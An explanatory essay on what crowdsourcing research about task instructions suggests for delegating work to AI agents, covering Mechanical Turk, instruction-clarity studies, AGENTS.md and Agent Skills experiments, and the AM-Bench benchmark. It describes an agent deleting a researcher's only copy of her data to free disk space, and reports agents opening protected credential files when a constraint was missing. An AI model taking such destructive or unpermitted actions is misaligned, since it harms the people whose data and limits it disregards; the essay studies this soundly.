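# What crowdsourcing research teaches about conveying intent to delegated AI agents

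## Delegating a task to a stranger or to an AI agent

Crowdsourcing means handing out work over the internet to a large group of people, mostly strangers. In its paid form, a person called the requester posts tasks on an online platform, and people called workers do them for money. Researchers have run experiments on this arrangement for nearly two decades. Many of these experiments concern the difficulty of conveying what the requester has in mind through a page of instructions, when the requester and worker will probably never talk.

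People who delegate work to AI agents now have much the same problem as crowdsourcing requesters. Someone types a request, leaves the agent to run for an hour or overnight, and comes back to a result. If the request left something out, there may be nobody around to supply it. How much we can learn about delegating to AI agents from crowdsourcing experiments depends on how similar the two cases are.

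### How a microtask platform worked

The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in late 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that hid a human chess master. Kauffman (2026), who once worked on the platform full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one time. They filled in surveys, collected data, moderated content and labelled material for training AI. Amazon closed the platform for good on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), but much of the research on this kind of work used it, so its rules are still worth knowing.

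Most of the work came as microtasks, which are small paid tasks that usually take minutes and that a requester posts to many workers at once. In Amazon's example, a requester splits a project to categorize 10,000 images into 10,000 separate tasks, and hundreds of workers can work on them at the same time. The requester can also pay several workers to label the same image and then combine their answers (researchers call this aggregation), for example by majority vote.

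To post a task, a requester wrote a title, a description and instructions, and set a reward and a time limit. Workers found the task in a list, and many previewed it before deciding whether to accept it. They skipped it if the pay looked too low for the effort or the work looked dull. Amazon warned requesters that no worker was obliged to take a task. A task's uptake is the share of workers who accept it after viewing it.

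Accepting a task started a timer. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a worker who got stuck could return the task with no effect on their rating, and if the time ran out, the task went back on the list for others. Once a worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. Approval released the payment, and the platform automatically approved any submission the requester had not judged within that time.

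A requester could reject work and withhold the fee if the answer seemed wrong or the worker had not followed the instructions. Workers who wrote guidelines for Turkopticon (2014), a site for reviewing requesters, warned that a rejection also stayed on the worker's record and could push the worker below the threshold for other requesters' tasks.

Requesters and workers could say little to each other during this process. According to Amazon's *Communicate with workers*, a requester could message only workers whose work they had already approved or rejected, so they could not start a conversation with someone doing the task for the first time. Workers could email a question, but Amazon told them that a reply might take a few days, and the timer on an accepted task kept running. A requester who turned work down with Amazon's *reject_assignment* command could include a message explaining why,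 but didn't have to.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) points out that a requester on a crowdsourcing platform typically sees only the submitted answers and has little idea what trouble workers ran into. According to *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017), workers short of better options attempt tasks they do not fully understand, and requesters who don't realize that their instructions were unclear take the poor results for cheating and refuse to pay. Both sides then trust the marketplace less, even if neither acted in bad faith.

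Freelance platforms, where a client hires one person for a larger job, allow more contact than microtask platforms, both before the hire and during the work. Pradhan and colleagues also describe how the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, works with annotators it trusts. The annotators label a batch, discuss and settle their disagreements, and rewrite the guidelines before the next batch. This takes far more time per label. Microtask platforms gave up this discussion for speed and low cost, so their workers depend heavily on the written instructions.

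### Agents and harnesses

"Agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A narrower definition is more useful for comparison with posted work: an agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, without approval at each step.

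The last condition is important here. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default waits for the user to approve every action, so a user who keeps that setting can supervise the agent's work in a way no Mechanical Turk requester could. But many users turn it off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by the time they had 750.

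A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its context and runs its tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The harness passes the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model produces an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the work is finished or something stops it.

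People also use "harness" loosely, and Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, tries to define it by four requirements: the cycle, the tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. The third requirement matters most for delegation. When an agent fails because it lacked a fact, the requester may never have written it down or the harness may have dropped it, so a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together.

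Most agent runs are short. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median stretch of work in Claude Code between one human message and the next stop lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (November 2026) covers agents for tasks that last days or weeks.

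Some people already run agents much like crowdsourced tasks, with posting, submission and approval but no payment or marketplace. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the software developer Holloran (2026) uses a small computer to start Claude Code five times a day on eight programming projects. The agent repairs failed automatic checks and builds features that Holloran filed as requests the night before. It then submits the changes, and Holloran reviews and accepts them.

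Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, explain why delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to a stranger. A person using a chatbot gets an answer in seconds, sees what was wrong with the request and fixes it. This is impractical when the answer takes hours, so the requester has to foresee misreadings and odd cases and address them in writing beforehand. Someone who has just released 10,000 images to hundreds of workers has the same problem, since a good part of the budget may be gone before anyone notices the first bad labels.

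### What the requester wants and what the requester wrote

The requester's intent is the result they want and the limits they want kept, whether or not they state them. Instructions are underspecified when they leave out something the intent requires. Nearly all instructions have such gaps, but most do no harm because the reader fills them in as the writer would have.

Even a simple task can leave a worker unsure what the requester wants. Pradhan and colleagues give the example of asking "Is there a dog in this image?" A Labrador on a lawn is easy to label, but suppose the images also include a wolf, a toy dog, a wax model in a museum and a real dog half hidden behind a sofa. These are boundary cases, items that the instructions do not clearly include or exclude. Someone collecting anything related to dogs will probably want all of them. Someone training a self-driving car cares about animals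 that the car must not hit, so the half-hidden dog counts, and presumably the wolf does too, but the wax model does not. Someone building the search function of an online shop may want the toy. A worker cannot tell from the images which of these people posted the task.

Requesters leave such things out because they are in a hurry, because the task seems obvious to them, or because they haven't noticed that other people picture dogs differently. Pradhan and colleagues add that a requester may not have fully worked out what they are looking for. Someone who has never thought about wax dogs, for example, has no ready answer about them and may only form one when asked.

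The same gap can arise when an agent does the work. Suppose a researcher whose computer is nearly full tells an agent to free 50 gigabytes of disk space, but doesn't say which files it must keep. The agent finds 20 gigabytes of temporary files, which is not enough, and then a 60-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for a year. It deletes the folder, which finishes the job with one command. If the folder held the only copy of her measurements, the agent followed her instruction exactly but destroyed data she needed.

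The agent achieved completion, meaning that it finished the work, but not compliance, which means keeping within the requester's limits, including any she never stated. Success requires both. The agent could instead have stopped after the temporary files and sent a clarification request, which is a question to the requester about the task, asked before or during the work. It would then have stayed within her limits, but the job would have been unfinished until she replied.

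Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a test of how agents handle incomplete requests, separate three things that can be unclear. The goal is the end result. The context is what someone needs to know to produce it, such as which files or which machine. A constraint is a limit on what they may do or must preserve along the way. Any of the three can be ambiguous, so that the information allows several readings, or missing, so that the requester does not give it at all. The disk-space request can go wrong in all six ways:

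| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out the disk," which could mean deleting files, compressing them or moving them elsewhere | "The disk is 97% full," with no request attached |
| Context | "Free 50 gigabytes on the data disk," on a computer with two data disks | "Free 50 gigabytes," on a computer with several disks |
| Constraint | "Don't delete anything important" | No word on which files must stay |

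The researcher's request belongs in the bottom right corner. A missing limit is harder to notice than an ambiguous word like "important", because nothing on the page points to it. The reader has to know already that people who ask for disk space usually care about some of their files.

The categories can overlap. In the image task, for example, it would be fair to say either that the word "dog" is ambiguous or that the requester's purpose is missing.

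### Ambiguity and difficulty

Ambiguous items and hard items are easy to confuse because both produce wrong answers and disagreement. Pradhan and colleagues separate them by asking what an expert could do. Suppose workers must say whether a photograph shows a dog. A blurred photograph of a husky or a wolf at dusk is hard, but a zoologist may well be able to identify the animal. A sharp photograph of a wolf in daylight is easy to identify but ambiguous, because even a zoologist doesn't know whether the requester meant "dog" to include wolves.

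In the disk-space example, a skilled administrator could work out, with difficulty, whether any program still uses the old folder. But whether the researcher would mind losing it depends on the researcher.

If workers make occasional and unrelated mistakes on hard items, aggregating their answers will remove most of the mistakes. But on an ambiguous item, as Pradhan and colleagues note, a majority vote finds the most common reading, which may not be the requester's. For example, if most people assume that toys don't count and the requester runs a toy shop, collecting more votes will make the wrong answer look better supported.

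Something similar should hold for better AI models. A more capable model should get more of the difficult items right. It may also guess better at what an ambiguous request means if it has clues, such as a note in the folder or a file name that mentions a paper in progress. Without clues, extra ability doesn't help it guess. This is the main reason to think that research on crowd workers could still be useful for agents that are far better than those workers at most of the tasks.

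Similar circumstances are a reason to look for similar behaviour, but they do not guarantee it, and the evidence in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* is about requesters. Petridis and colleagues had 16 professionals write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI, and found that they treated the AI much like a crowd worker who takes instructions literally. Nobody ran the instructions, so the study shows only what experienced users expected of agents built on the models of 2025, and those expectations may have been wrong.

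Researchers need to test which of the effects they have measured on workers also appear in agents. A typical crowdsourcing experiment makes one change, such as adding an example to the instructions, and compares the workers who saw it with those who didn't. If the same change shifts agents' results in the same direction, the lesson carries over as a practical rule, even if the cause is different. For example, a worker may skim a long page of instructions because reading time is unpaid, but an agent that misses a line on that page must do so for some other reason.

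## Written instructions: what more detail achieves

In studies of both crowd workers and AI agents, adding detail to underspecified instructions helped less often than one might expect. Guides for requesters recommend spelling out the steps, defining the terms and explaining what would get work rejected. Researchers tested this advice on crowd workers in the 2010s and began testing similar advice on AI agents in 2026.

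### Which pages look clear

Workers report that unclear tasks are common. Gadiraju and colleagues surveyed 100 workers on CrowdFlower, another crowdsourcing platform. About half said that up to 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, 37% put the share between 31% and 60%, and 14% put it above 60%. Workers blamed vague instructions, difficult English and missing examples, but also "too many words".

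Gadiraju and colleagues divide clarity into two parts. Goal clarity is how well a worker can tell what result the requester wants, and role clarity is how well the worker can tell what steps to take. In the dog-labelling task, a worker has role clarity without goal clarity if they know to click yes or no under each picture but don't know whether a wolf counts as a dog.

Gadiraju and colleagues took 7,100 tasks from a year of Mechanical Turk postings and had five workers rate the clarity of each from 1 to 5. Overall clarity averaged 3.77, and goal and role clarity both averaged 3.76. Overall clarity correlated strongly with both goal clarity (0.85) and role clarity (0.86), and the researchers conclude that requesters should take equal care over both. The advice is sensible, but the correlations are weak support for it, because the same worker gave all three ratings on one form and people who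 like a page tend to rate it higher on every question.

A task's clarity did not correlate with its complexity, which a separate model estimated. This fits the distinction between ambiguity and difficulty, since instructions can describe a hard task clearly.

The same researchers trained a statistical model to predict a task's clarity rating from its text and settings. Such a tool could warn requesters about a confusing page before they post it. Gadiraju and colleagues call the model accurate, but its predictions missed the workers' average rating by 0.40 points on average. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.53, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, guessing the mean of 3.77 for every task would miss by about 0.42, which is barely worse than the model. In the model, longer descriptions and more images went with clearer tasks, while external links and long words in the title went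 with less clear ones, but this is weak evidence at best.

A more basic problem is that the raters judged only how clear a page looked, without doing the tasks. The instruction "Label every picture that contains a dog" would get a 5 for clarity even from a worker who is confidently wrong about what the requester means by "dog."

### Eight versions of one task

In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) set out to document how bad task instructions were, and then to measure which guidelines improved results. In the first study, workers rated screenshots of 135 real Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different requester, on their vocabulary, their description of the data wanted and the order of their instructions. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5, much better than Wu and Quinn expected.

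An expert then checked the same tasks against seven common guidelines. Most requesters followed most of them, and 81% defined what each answer meant. But 77% did not explain what they would accept or reject, even though a rejection hurt the worker.

Wu and Quinn suspect that survivorship bias explains part of the good ratings. Requesters who write confusing tasks get poor results, and many of them presumably improve or give up, so most current tasks come from people who got good enough results to keep posting. Of the 135 requesters, 128 had posted tasks before. People who delegate to an AI agent for the first time haven't been through this filter, so their instructions may well be worse than the ones in this sample.

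The second study was an experiment. Workers had to extract information from a picture under certain constraints and enter web addresses in shortened form. Wu and Quinn wrote a control version of the instructions that broke all seven guidelines, and seven more versions that each followed one guideline and broke the other six. Fifteen workers did each version, 120 in all. The differences from the control, in percentage points, were as follows:

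| Guideline followed | Loss of uptake | Difference in accuracy, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | 20 | 3 |
| Define what each answer means | 26 | 10 |
| State the format | 21 | 10 |
| Name the tools to use | 18 | 30 |
| Give examples | 11 | 20 |
| Explain what the requester will accept | 45 | 3 |
| Make every question answerable on its own | 20 | 20 |
| *Smallest significant difference* | *28* | *32* |

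No guideline had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but with 15 workers per version, the experiment could have detected only very large effects. Even the 30-point difference from naming the tools was not significant, though a difference that size would matter a great deal to a requester if it were real.

Wu and Quinn then compared every version with every other and found that naming tools beat the version with independent questions by 50 points, and giving examples beat it by 40. Part of each gap is probably luck, because the version with independent questions did 20 points worse than the control, and it is hard to see why making questions independent would hurt anyone's accuracy. They also report a significant 40-point gap between naming tools and explaining what the requester will accept, but by their own figures the gap is at most 33 points, which would not be significant.

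The kind of mistake workers made is better evidence. Many forgot to shorten the web address. Naming a tool for shortening addresses, or showing a shortened one, dealt with this mistake, but bullet points did not. This suggests that a detail helps when it supplies something workers are missing, and that the amount of detail matters much less.

The only significant effect on uptake was that fewer workers took the version explaining what work the requester would accept. Wu and Quinn attribute this to its length, 199 words against an average of about 91 for the others. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. A paragraph about how the requester might refuse to pay could put workers off even if it were short.

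The control's uptake may also have been high by chance. Uptake for every other version was at least 11 points lower, although most were about as short as the control. The long version's uptake was 19 to 35 points below that of the other six guidelines, which is still a large gap.

### Instructions that workers skip

Detailed instructions can only help workers who read them. In *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, Rothwell, Carter and colleagues (2015) measured how many workers read instructions by posting a fake geography quiz. The second paragraph of its instructions explained that the quiz was an experiment and gave a secret answer to enter for every question. Only 25% of 509 ordinary workers passed, as did 27% of 297 workers with a record of good answers on earlier tasks.

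A conspicuous warning at the top of the instructions raised the pass rates to 47% and 41%. When Rothwell and colleagues put the answer in the task's title, 57% of ordinary workers and 80% of those with a good record passed. So even workers with a good record mostly skipped the instructions, but they looked at the title.

Workers can easily skip the instructions for a geography quiz, since everyone knows how to answer quiz questions. More workers might read the instructions for an unfamiliar job. But workers also miss a requester's unusual wishes this way, because the task looks familiar and they don't read far enough to find the exception.

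Rothwell and colleagues also tried moving the guidance out of the instructions. Workers marked the names of people, programmes, channels and genres in sentences about television and other media. One group retyped each sentence and inserted tags by hand, with the rules at the top of the page. The other group filled in a labelled box for each kind of name and could open the rules for that box beside it. Although the instructions were the same, 45.5% of workers failed the entry quiz with the first layout and 11.1% with the second. Accuracy afterwards was similar, at 89% and 92%, presumably because the quiz had already removed the confused workers. Only 26 workers took part, but the difference in failures is large.

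Evidence from real tasks on a much larger scale is more favourable to long pages. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, analysed 27 million microtasks from one marketplace between 2012 and 2016. They had no correct answers to check against, so they measured disagreement, the share of pairs of workers who gave different answers to the same question about the same item. Median disagreement was 14.7% on pages of up to 466 words and 10.8% on longer ones. The benefit was pronounced for information-gathering tasks and absent for simple rating tasks.

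The study is correlational. Requesters who write long instructions may also choose better questions and pay more, and Jain and colleagues had no data on pay. Workers can also agree because they share the same misreading, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Workers took no longer to pick up tasks with longer pages, or to complete them. Jain and colleagues infer that long descriptions don't discourage anyone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and Quinn, because the two studies measured different things. A task that half its previewers turn down has poor uptake, but on a busy platform someone else may still start it within minutes. The unchanged working time may also mean that many workers didn't read the extra words, a possibility that Rothwell's quiz makes hard to dismiss. And a worker who does many items from one batch needs to read the page only once, so the extra reading would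 hardly affect the median time per item.

Disagreement differed more clearly with two features of the task page, text boxes and prominent examples. Median disagreement was 16.0% on tasks with text boxes and 10.2% on those without, though part of this gap arises because typed answers count as different even if they differ by one letter. Tasks with a prominent example had a median disagreement of 10.1%, against 12.8% for those without. Workers also started tasks with such an example sooner, after a median of 23 minutes instead of 105, but fewer than 100 of the roughly 3,000 kinds of task had one.

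### Saying what the work is for

Requesters can also explain why they want the work done. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, tested this on Zooniverse, a website where unpaid volunteers help scientists classify images. They emailed 3,300 randomly chosen volunteers, asking them to answer six questions about photographs of Kenyan rangeland, such as whether they showed trees or animals. A third got a plain invitation. Another third read an extra sentence about how their answers would help crowd science and machine learning, and the rest read one about how their work would save the researchers from hiring student assistants. The project pages had similar additions.

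Of the 197 people who took part, those who read about the scientific benefit got every question about an image right 49% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read the plain invitation. Those who read about saving labour did so 45% of the time, but their improvement over the plain invitation could easily be chance. Both groups also classified fewer images than volunteers with the plain invitation, who did more than twice as many as those who read about saving labour. After Lyons and Zhang weighted the totals for quality, the three groups did not differ significantly.

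The added sentences don't explain what counts as a tree, so this result isn't proof that a clear goal improves work. Lyons and Zhang think the sentences changed who took part or how carefully people worked, but they can't separate the two effects because volunteers chose whether to join.

A statement of purpose can also give information about the task, as when a worker labelling dogs learns that the pictures will train a self-driving car. Lyons and Zhang did not test this kind of statement, though it seems more likely to help an agent than the kind they tested.

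### Longer instructions for agents

In the study by Petridis and colleagues, 16 professionals wrote longer instructions for an AI than for a human colleague, averaging 346 words compared with 175. They had 20 minutes for each set of instructions, and the lengths varied widely.

Much of the extra text set restrictions. All 16 participants specified the outputs they wanted from the AI, often down to a template, and eight listed the sources it should consult. Several added conditions under which it had to stop and report. One participant feared that an AI told to "use a database" would set up a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to pick a simple one. Another said they would never hand a person 5,000 files, because human attention is valuable. The participants assumed that an AI needs more explanation than a person and can read it with almost no effort.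 These beliefs don't show whether an agent does better with 346 words than with 175.

Experiments on programming agents come closer to an answer. Many software projects now include a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent receives at the start of every session. It typically describes how the project is organized, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. These files averaged 641 words. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed a set of tests.

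The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2 points. Both differences could be due to chance. The generated files also increased the cost of running the agents by 23%. On 300 further tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, generated files made almost no difference to success and added 20% to the cost. The length of the file had no significant effect.

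The agents followed the files closely, unlike Rothwell's workers, who ignored their instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a program for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average. When no file mentioned it, they used it less than once in a hundred tasks. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more of the project. But the project overviews in many of the files did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner, apparently because they could find it by looking around the project themselves.

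Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models and reached a similar result. Claude Code solved 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, solved 59% without and 57% with. Letting the agents look up reference pages on demand didn't help either. However, the test had only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculates that even a true difference of 30 percentage points would have been statistically significant just 57% of the time.

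Khatri checked whether one more piece of information would have made the nearly passing attempts succeed, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one case, the program had to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, though a requester might say that early renewal was a requirement nobody had written down.

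Neither experiment shows that instructions are useless to agents, because the agents without a file still had a description of the task. Gloaguen and colleagues found that many of the original descriptions were too vague to test fairly, so they had an AI rewrite all 138 into precise specifications, with a section on expected behaviour. By the time the experiment began, most of the gaps that matter to this comparison had gone. (Benchmarks such as AM-Bench do the reverse and remove information on purpose.)

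The scoring also favours the agents without a file, because the tests check only whether the finished code works. Much of what developers put in these files is about how to do the work, such as which tools to use, how to format code and what to leave alone. An agent can break all of a project's conventions and still pass. If the developers care about those conventions, an agent that follows them has done better work, but the percentages don't measure this.

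In Khatri's experiment, one project's file included a useful line, a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average working time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This comes from five tasks and could be chance, but the effect is plausible. The warning gave the agent information it could otherwise get only by running the tests, unlike the folder layout, which it could find out for itself.

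### Documents that teach the task

Some extra text helps agents a great deal. Agent Skills are documents that explain how to do a particular kind of work, and the harness supplies them when they are relevant. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without such documents on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and harness. On tasks with a single document, the pass rate rose from 32% to 50%. Sorting the tasks by the length of their documents gives this:

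| Length of the documents | Tasks | Passed without | Passed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% |
| Standard | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% |

The longest documents hardly helped, but only five tasks had them, and those may have been tasks that no document could help with. *SkillsBench* did not test the same document at four lengths. The same caution applies to the number of documents. Tasks with two or three documents gained 19 points and tasks with four or more gained 10, a difference *SkillsBench* attributes partly to conflicting guidance. This is only indirect evidence that agents lose track when they have many instructions to follow at once, because one document can contain a single instruction or fifty.

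A more controlled study, *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), rewrote the documents for 30 of these tasks at different levels of detail. Two models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and GPT-5.5, both did better with a document than without. But GPT-5.5 did worse with every rewritten version than with the original, and the study suggests that low-level steps may duplicate or interfere with the plans of a model that already plans well. The benefit of documents seems to be smaller in software projects than across the many fields *SkillsBench* covers. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) summarizes another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which skills brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse by conflicting with the project.

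These results probably differ from those of the AGENTS.md experiments because a skill gives the agent a method it may not know, whereas a project overview gives it facts it can look up in a few seconds. The pattern was much the same in Wu and Quinn's task, where the useful additions were the ones about shortening the address.

### What carries over from workers to agents

Reading instructions takes a crowd worker unpaid time, but with an agent it costs the requester money. An agent has no unpaid time to save by skipping, and the harness normally gives the model the whole file. Models may still use some parts better than others. Khatri cites research from 2024 in which they often made little use of material in the middle of a long text, though that may no longer hold for current models. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the requester pays about a fifth more per task when the agent has an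 instruction file. Part of this pays for extra reasoning, since GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text on the SWE-bench tasks with generated files.

Mechanical Turk workers mostly didn't read superfluous instructions, so requesters rarely had to consider the risk of someone following them, but an agent is liable to carry them out. If a file recommends running all the tests after each change, the agent will probably do so even when the change is to a comment. Short instructions are therefore better for both workers and agents, but the way to shorten them differs. The important exception has to go where workers will see it, in the title or beside the answer box, while the first things to cut for agents are facts they can look up and orders that don't apply to the job.

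Longer instructions can put crowd workers off a task, but an agent starts on whatever the requester gives it, so a requester can add 100 words about unusual cases without reducing uptake. However, an agent will also start on hopeless instructions as readily as on good ones, so the requester no longer gets the warning that workers gave by avoiding a page when something was wrong with it or with the pay. And if the Zooniverse sentences worked by attracting more careful people, they won't have that effect with an agent.

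Naming the tools to use is the best supported of the specific guidelines. It produced the largest gain in Wu and Quinn's experiment, although the gain was not significant, and it greatly changes agents' behaviour. It affects their success only if the tool matters to the result. A requester who needs a certain program used should name it, and can expect an agent to comply more reliably than a worker would.

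The evidence for specifying a format is weaker in both crowdsourcing and agent research. Stating the format made a difference of only 10 points in Wu and Quinn's experiment, which could easily be due to chance, and none of the agent experiments varied it. Specifying the format takes only a line, so it is probably worth doing whenever another program or person has to use the output, but this advice rests more on common sense than on experiments.

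The case for stating acceptance criteria is stronger with agents than with crowd workers. Explaining them to workers was associated with the largest loss of uptake and no visible gain in accuracy, so the 77% of requesters who left them out may have lost little. With an agent there is no uptake to lose, but the benefit is untested, because Gloaguen and colleagues gave every agent a description of the expected behaviour. The benefit should be greatest where the agent might otherwise finish the job regardless of the harm. The researcher who asked for 50 gigabytes of disk space could have added that she would accept less if reaching 50 required deleting something she couldn't replace, which would have given the agent a reason to stop at 20.

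## What workers and agents do when something is left out

Workers often fill a gap in the instructions with whatever is normal for them. In tests of WingIt, a method for repairing unclear instructions, some workers entered prices in their own currency. Such an answer looks finished, and the requester may not notice that the worker guessed. AI agents guess too, and whether the requester finds out depends a good deal on what the instructions left out.

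### Groups of workers with different readings

Because people share habits, many make the same guess. Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, developed a way to find groups of workers who read a task alike. Workers marked the entities (roughly, the people, places and things) in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and a program grouped the workers by how similar their marks were. Suppose one worker marks only "Paris" in "the mayor of Paris" and another marks the whole phrase. If the two differ in this way in sentence after sentence, they are probably following different rules rather than just making slips.

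Kairam and Heer found groups of workers whose readings differed but were all valid. No single group in either collection centred on the experts' labels, and the groups differed from the experts in systematic ways. The reading that wins a majority vote may therefore not be the experts' reading. A requester can look at the groups to see the competing readings, then choose one and put it in the instructions.

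Ambiguity is only one cause of disagreement. Items can also be hard, and people who understand a question can still answer it differently, for example when judging whether an online comment is offensive. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a method that separates ambiguity from real differences of judgment and treats each with its own remedy. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, the method reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and disagreement by 22.2% when people rated how similar two words are, and by 25.7% and 11.2% when they rated how toxic online comments are. In a simulation, applying one remedy to every item reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other. So a requester can use disagreement to find items to look at, but rewriting the instructions will help with only some of them.

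### What language models assume by default

When a prompt leaves something out, a language model falls back on defaults from its training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often these defaults match what a requester wants but hasn't said. They compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and automated checks measured how often the answers also met the other ten.

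In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. They did much better with format requirements (70.7%) than with conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning travellers about weather that could spoil their plans. Like the wolf in the dog-labelling task, a conditional requirement matters only for some items, so people easily forget to put it in the instructions, and whoever follows them has trouble guessing it.

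Prompt writers also seem to tend to state requirements that a model would meet anyway, though the evidence comes from a small sample. Yang and colleagues took 21 of their requirements from published prompts for the three jobs. Only three of these were conditional, and the models met 65.2% of the 21 when the prompt didn't state them.

The guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt contained, performance varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. Switching to a newer version of the model could also undo a good guess. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, so a requester who relied on that default would have got it less often with the same prompt.

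Stating every requirement can also make a model miss more of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each stood alone in a prompt, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were writing single answers, so current agents probably guess unstated requirements better and follow longer lists. The difference between kinds of requirement seems more likely to last, because a model can learn from its training how people usually like a summary laid out, but not one requester's exceptions.

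### Forty-eight tasks with information removed

Huang and colleagues used AM-Bench to test what agents do about gaps in a request during a longer job. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and compiling a sales report. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version is a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal includes the file's name but not what to do with it.

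Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete version. An agent completed a task if it produced the right output and took the required steps. It complied if it avoided everything the complete version ruled out, even if the version it received omitted the rule.

| What was unclear | Completion | Compliance | Success |
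|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals and unclear constraints had nearly opposite effects. Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, but agents still complied with the constraints in more than 90% of runs. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, so agents mostly finished the job but broke the constraints.

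Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points. It also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that agents used, from an average of 107,000 per run with complete instructions to 173,600. Much of the increase probably came from searching. Huang and colleagues looked closely at one model, GLM-5.3, in the Codex harness. On the tasks they could compare, it consulted irrelevant sources in 75% of runs with ambiguous context and in 1% with complete instructions.

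OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models narrowly led when the instructions were complete but had the two lowest average success rates when they were incomplete. This fits the argument that an agent can be good at the work without knowing what the requester wants.

### How much the scoring explains

The test made the zero in the last row almost inevitable. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids it to open certain protected files, including a "validation packet", and the description of the tool that fetches the packet warns that it exposes credentials. The version with the missing constraint drops both the ban and the warning, and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the packet is therefore following the request, but Huang and colleagues count this as a violation.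 Their guide for writing these versions allowed such instructions, so other tasks presumably include them too.

Even without the invitation, an agent can't be expected to obey a ban it can't infer. The zero therefore doesn't measure how often agents break limits that a sensible person would guess, such as not deleting the only copy of someone's data. The ambiguous version is somewhat fairer because the request still bans clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of submitting the work. The most useful figure for a requester may be the 98.7% in the first row, which shows that agents nearly always kept the limits when the request stated them.

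The completion scores have a milder form of the same problem. An agent that receives only a file name fails unless it happens to count the lines. Agents could also fail on procedure. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it skipped the step of listing its tools, although its report passed the output checks.

The time limit appears to have had little effect on the results. Huang and colleagues stopped every run after 300 seconds, which cut off between 3.9% and 9.5% of runs, depending on the version. Excluding those runs raises success by at most three points and keeps the versions in the same order. But five-minute tasks are weak evidence about an agent that works overnight and may have hours to discover a gap or make it worse.

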